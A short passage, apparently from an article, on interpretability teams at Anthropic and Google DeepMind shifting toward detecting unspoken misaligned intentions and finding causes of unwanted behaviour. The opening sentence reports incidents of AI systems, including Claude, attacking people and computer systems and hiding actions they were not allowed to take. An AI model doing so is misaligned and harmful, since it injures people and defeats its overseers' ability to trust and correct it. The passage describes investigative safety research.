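The team also investigates incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real people and computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators want to know what the model was representing when it acted and which part of the situation led to the decision. They need an answer in time to affect how the company trains and deploys the model, and they can use a partial explanation if it is correct about the point in question.

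Anthropic's team now concentrates on detecting misaligned intentions that a model does not put into words and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. It still does some basic research on how models think and how they generalise from training, but it studies them at several levels of description, not only at the level of the smallest components. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, when neurons still looked unpromising and sparse autoencoders had given disappointing results. Anthropic changed direction just as other researchers were reporting that the smallest components might be interpretable after all.
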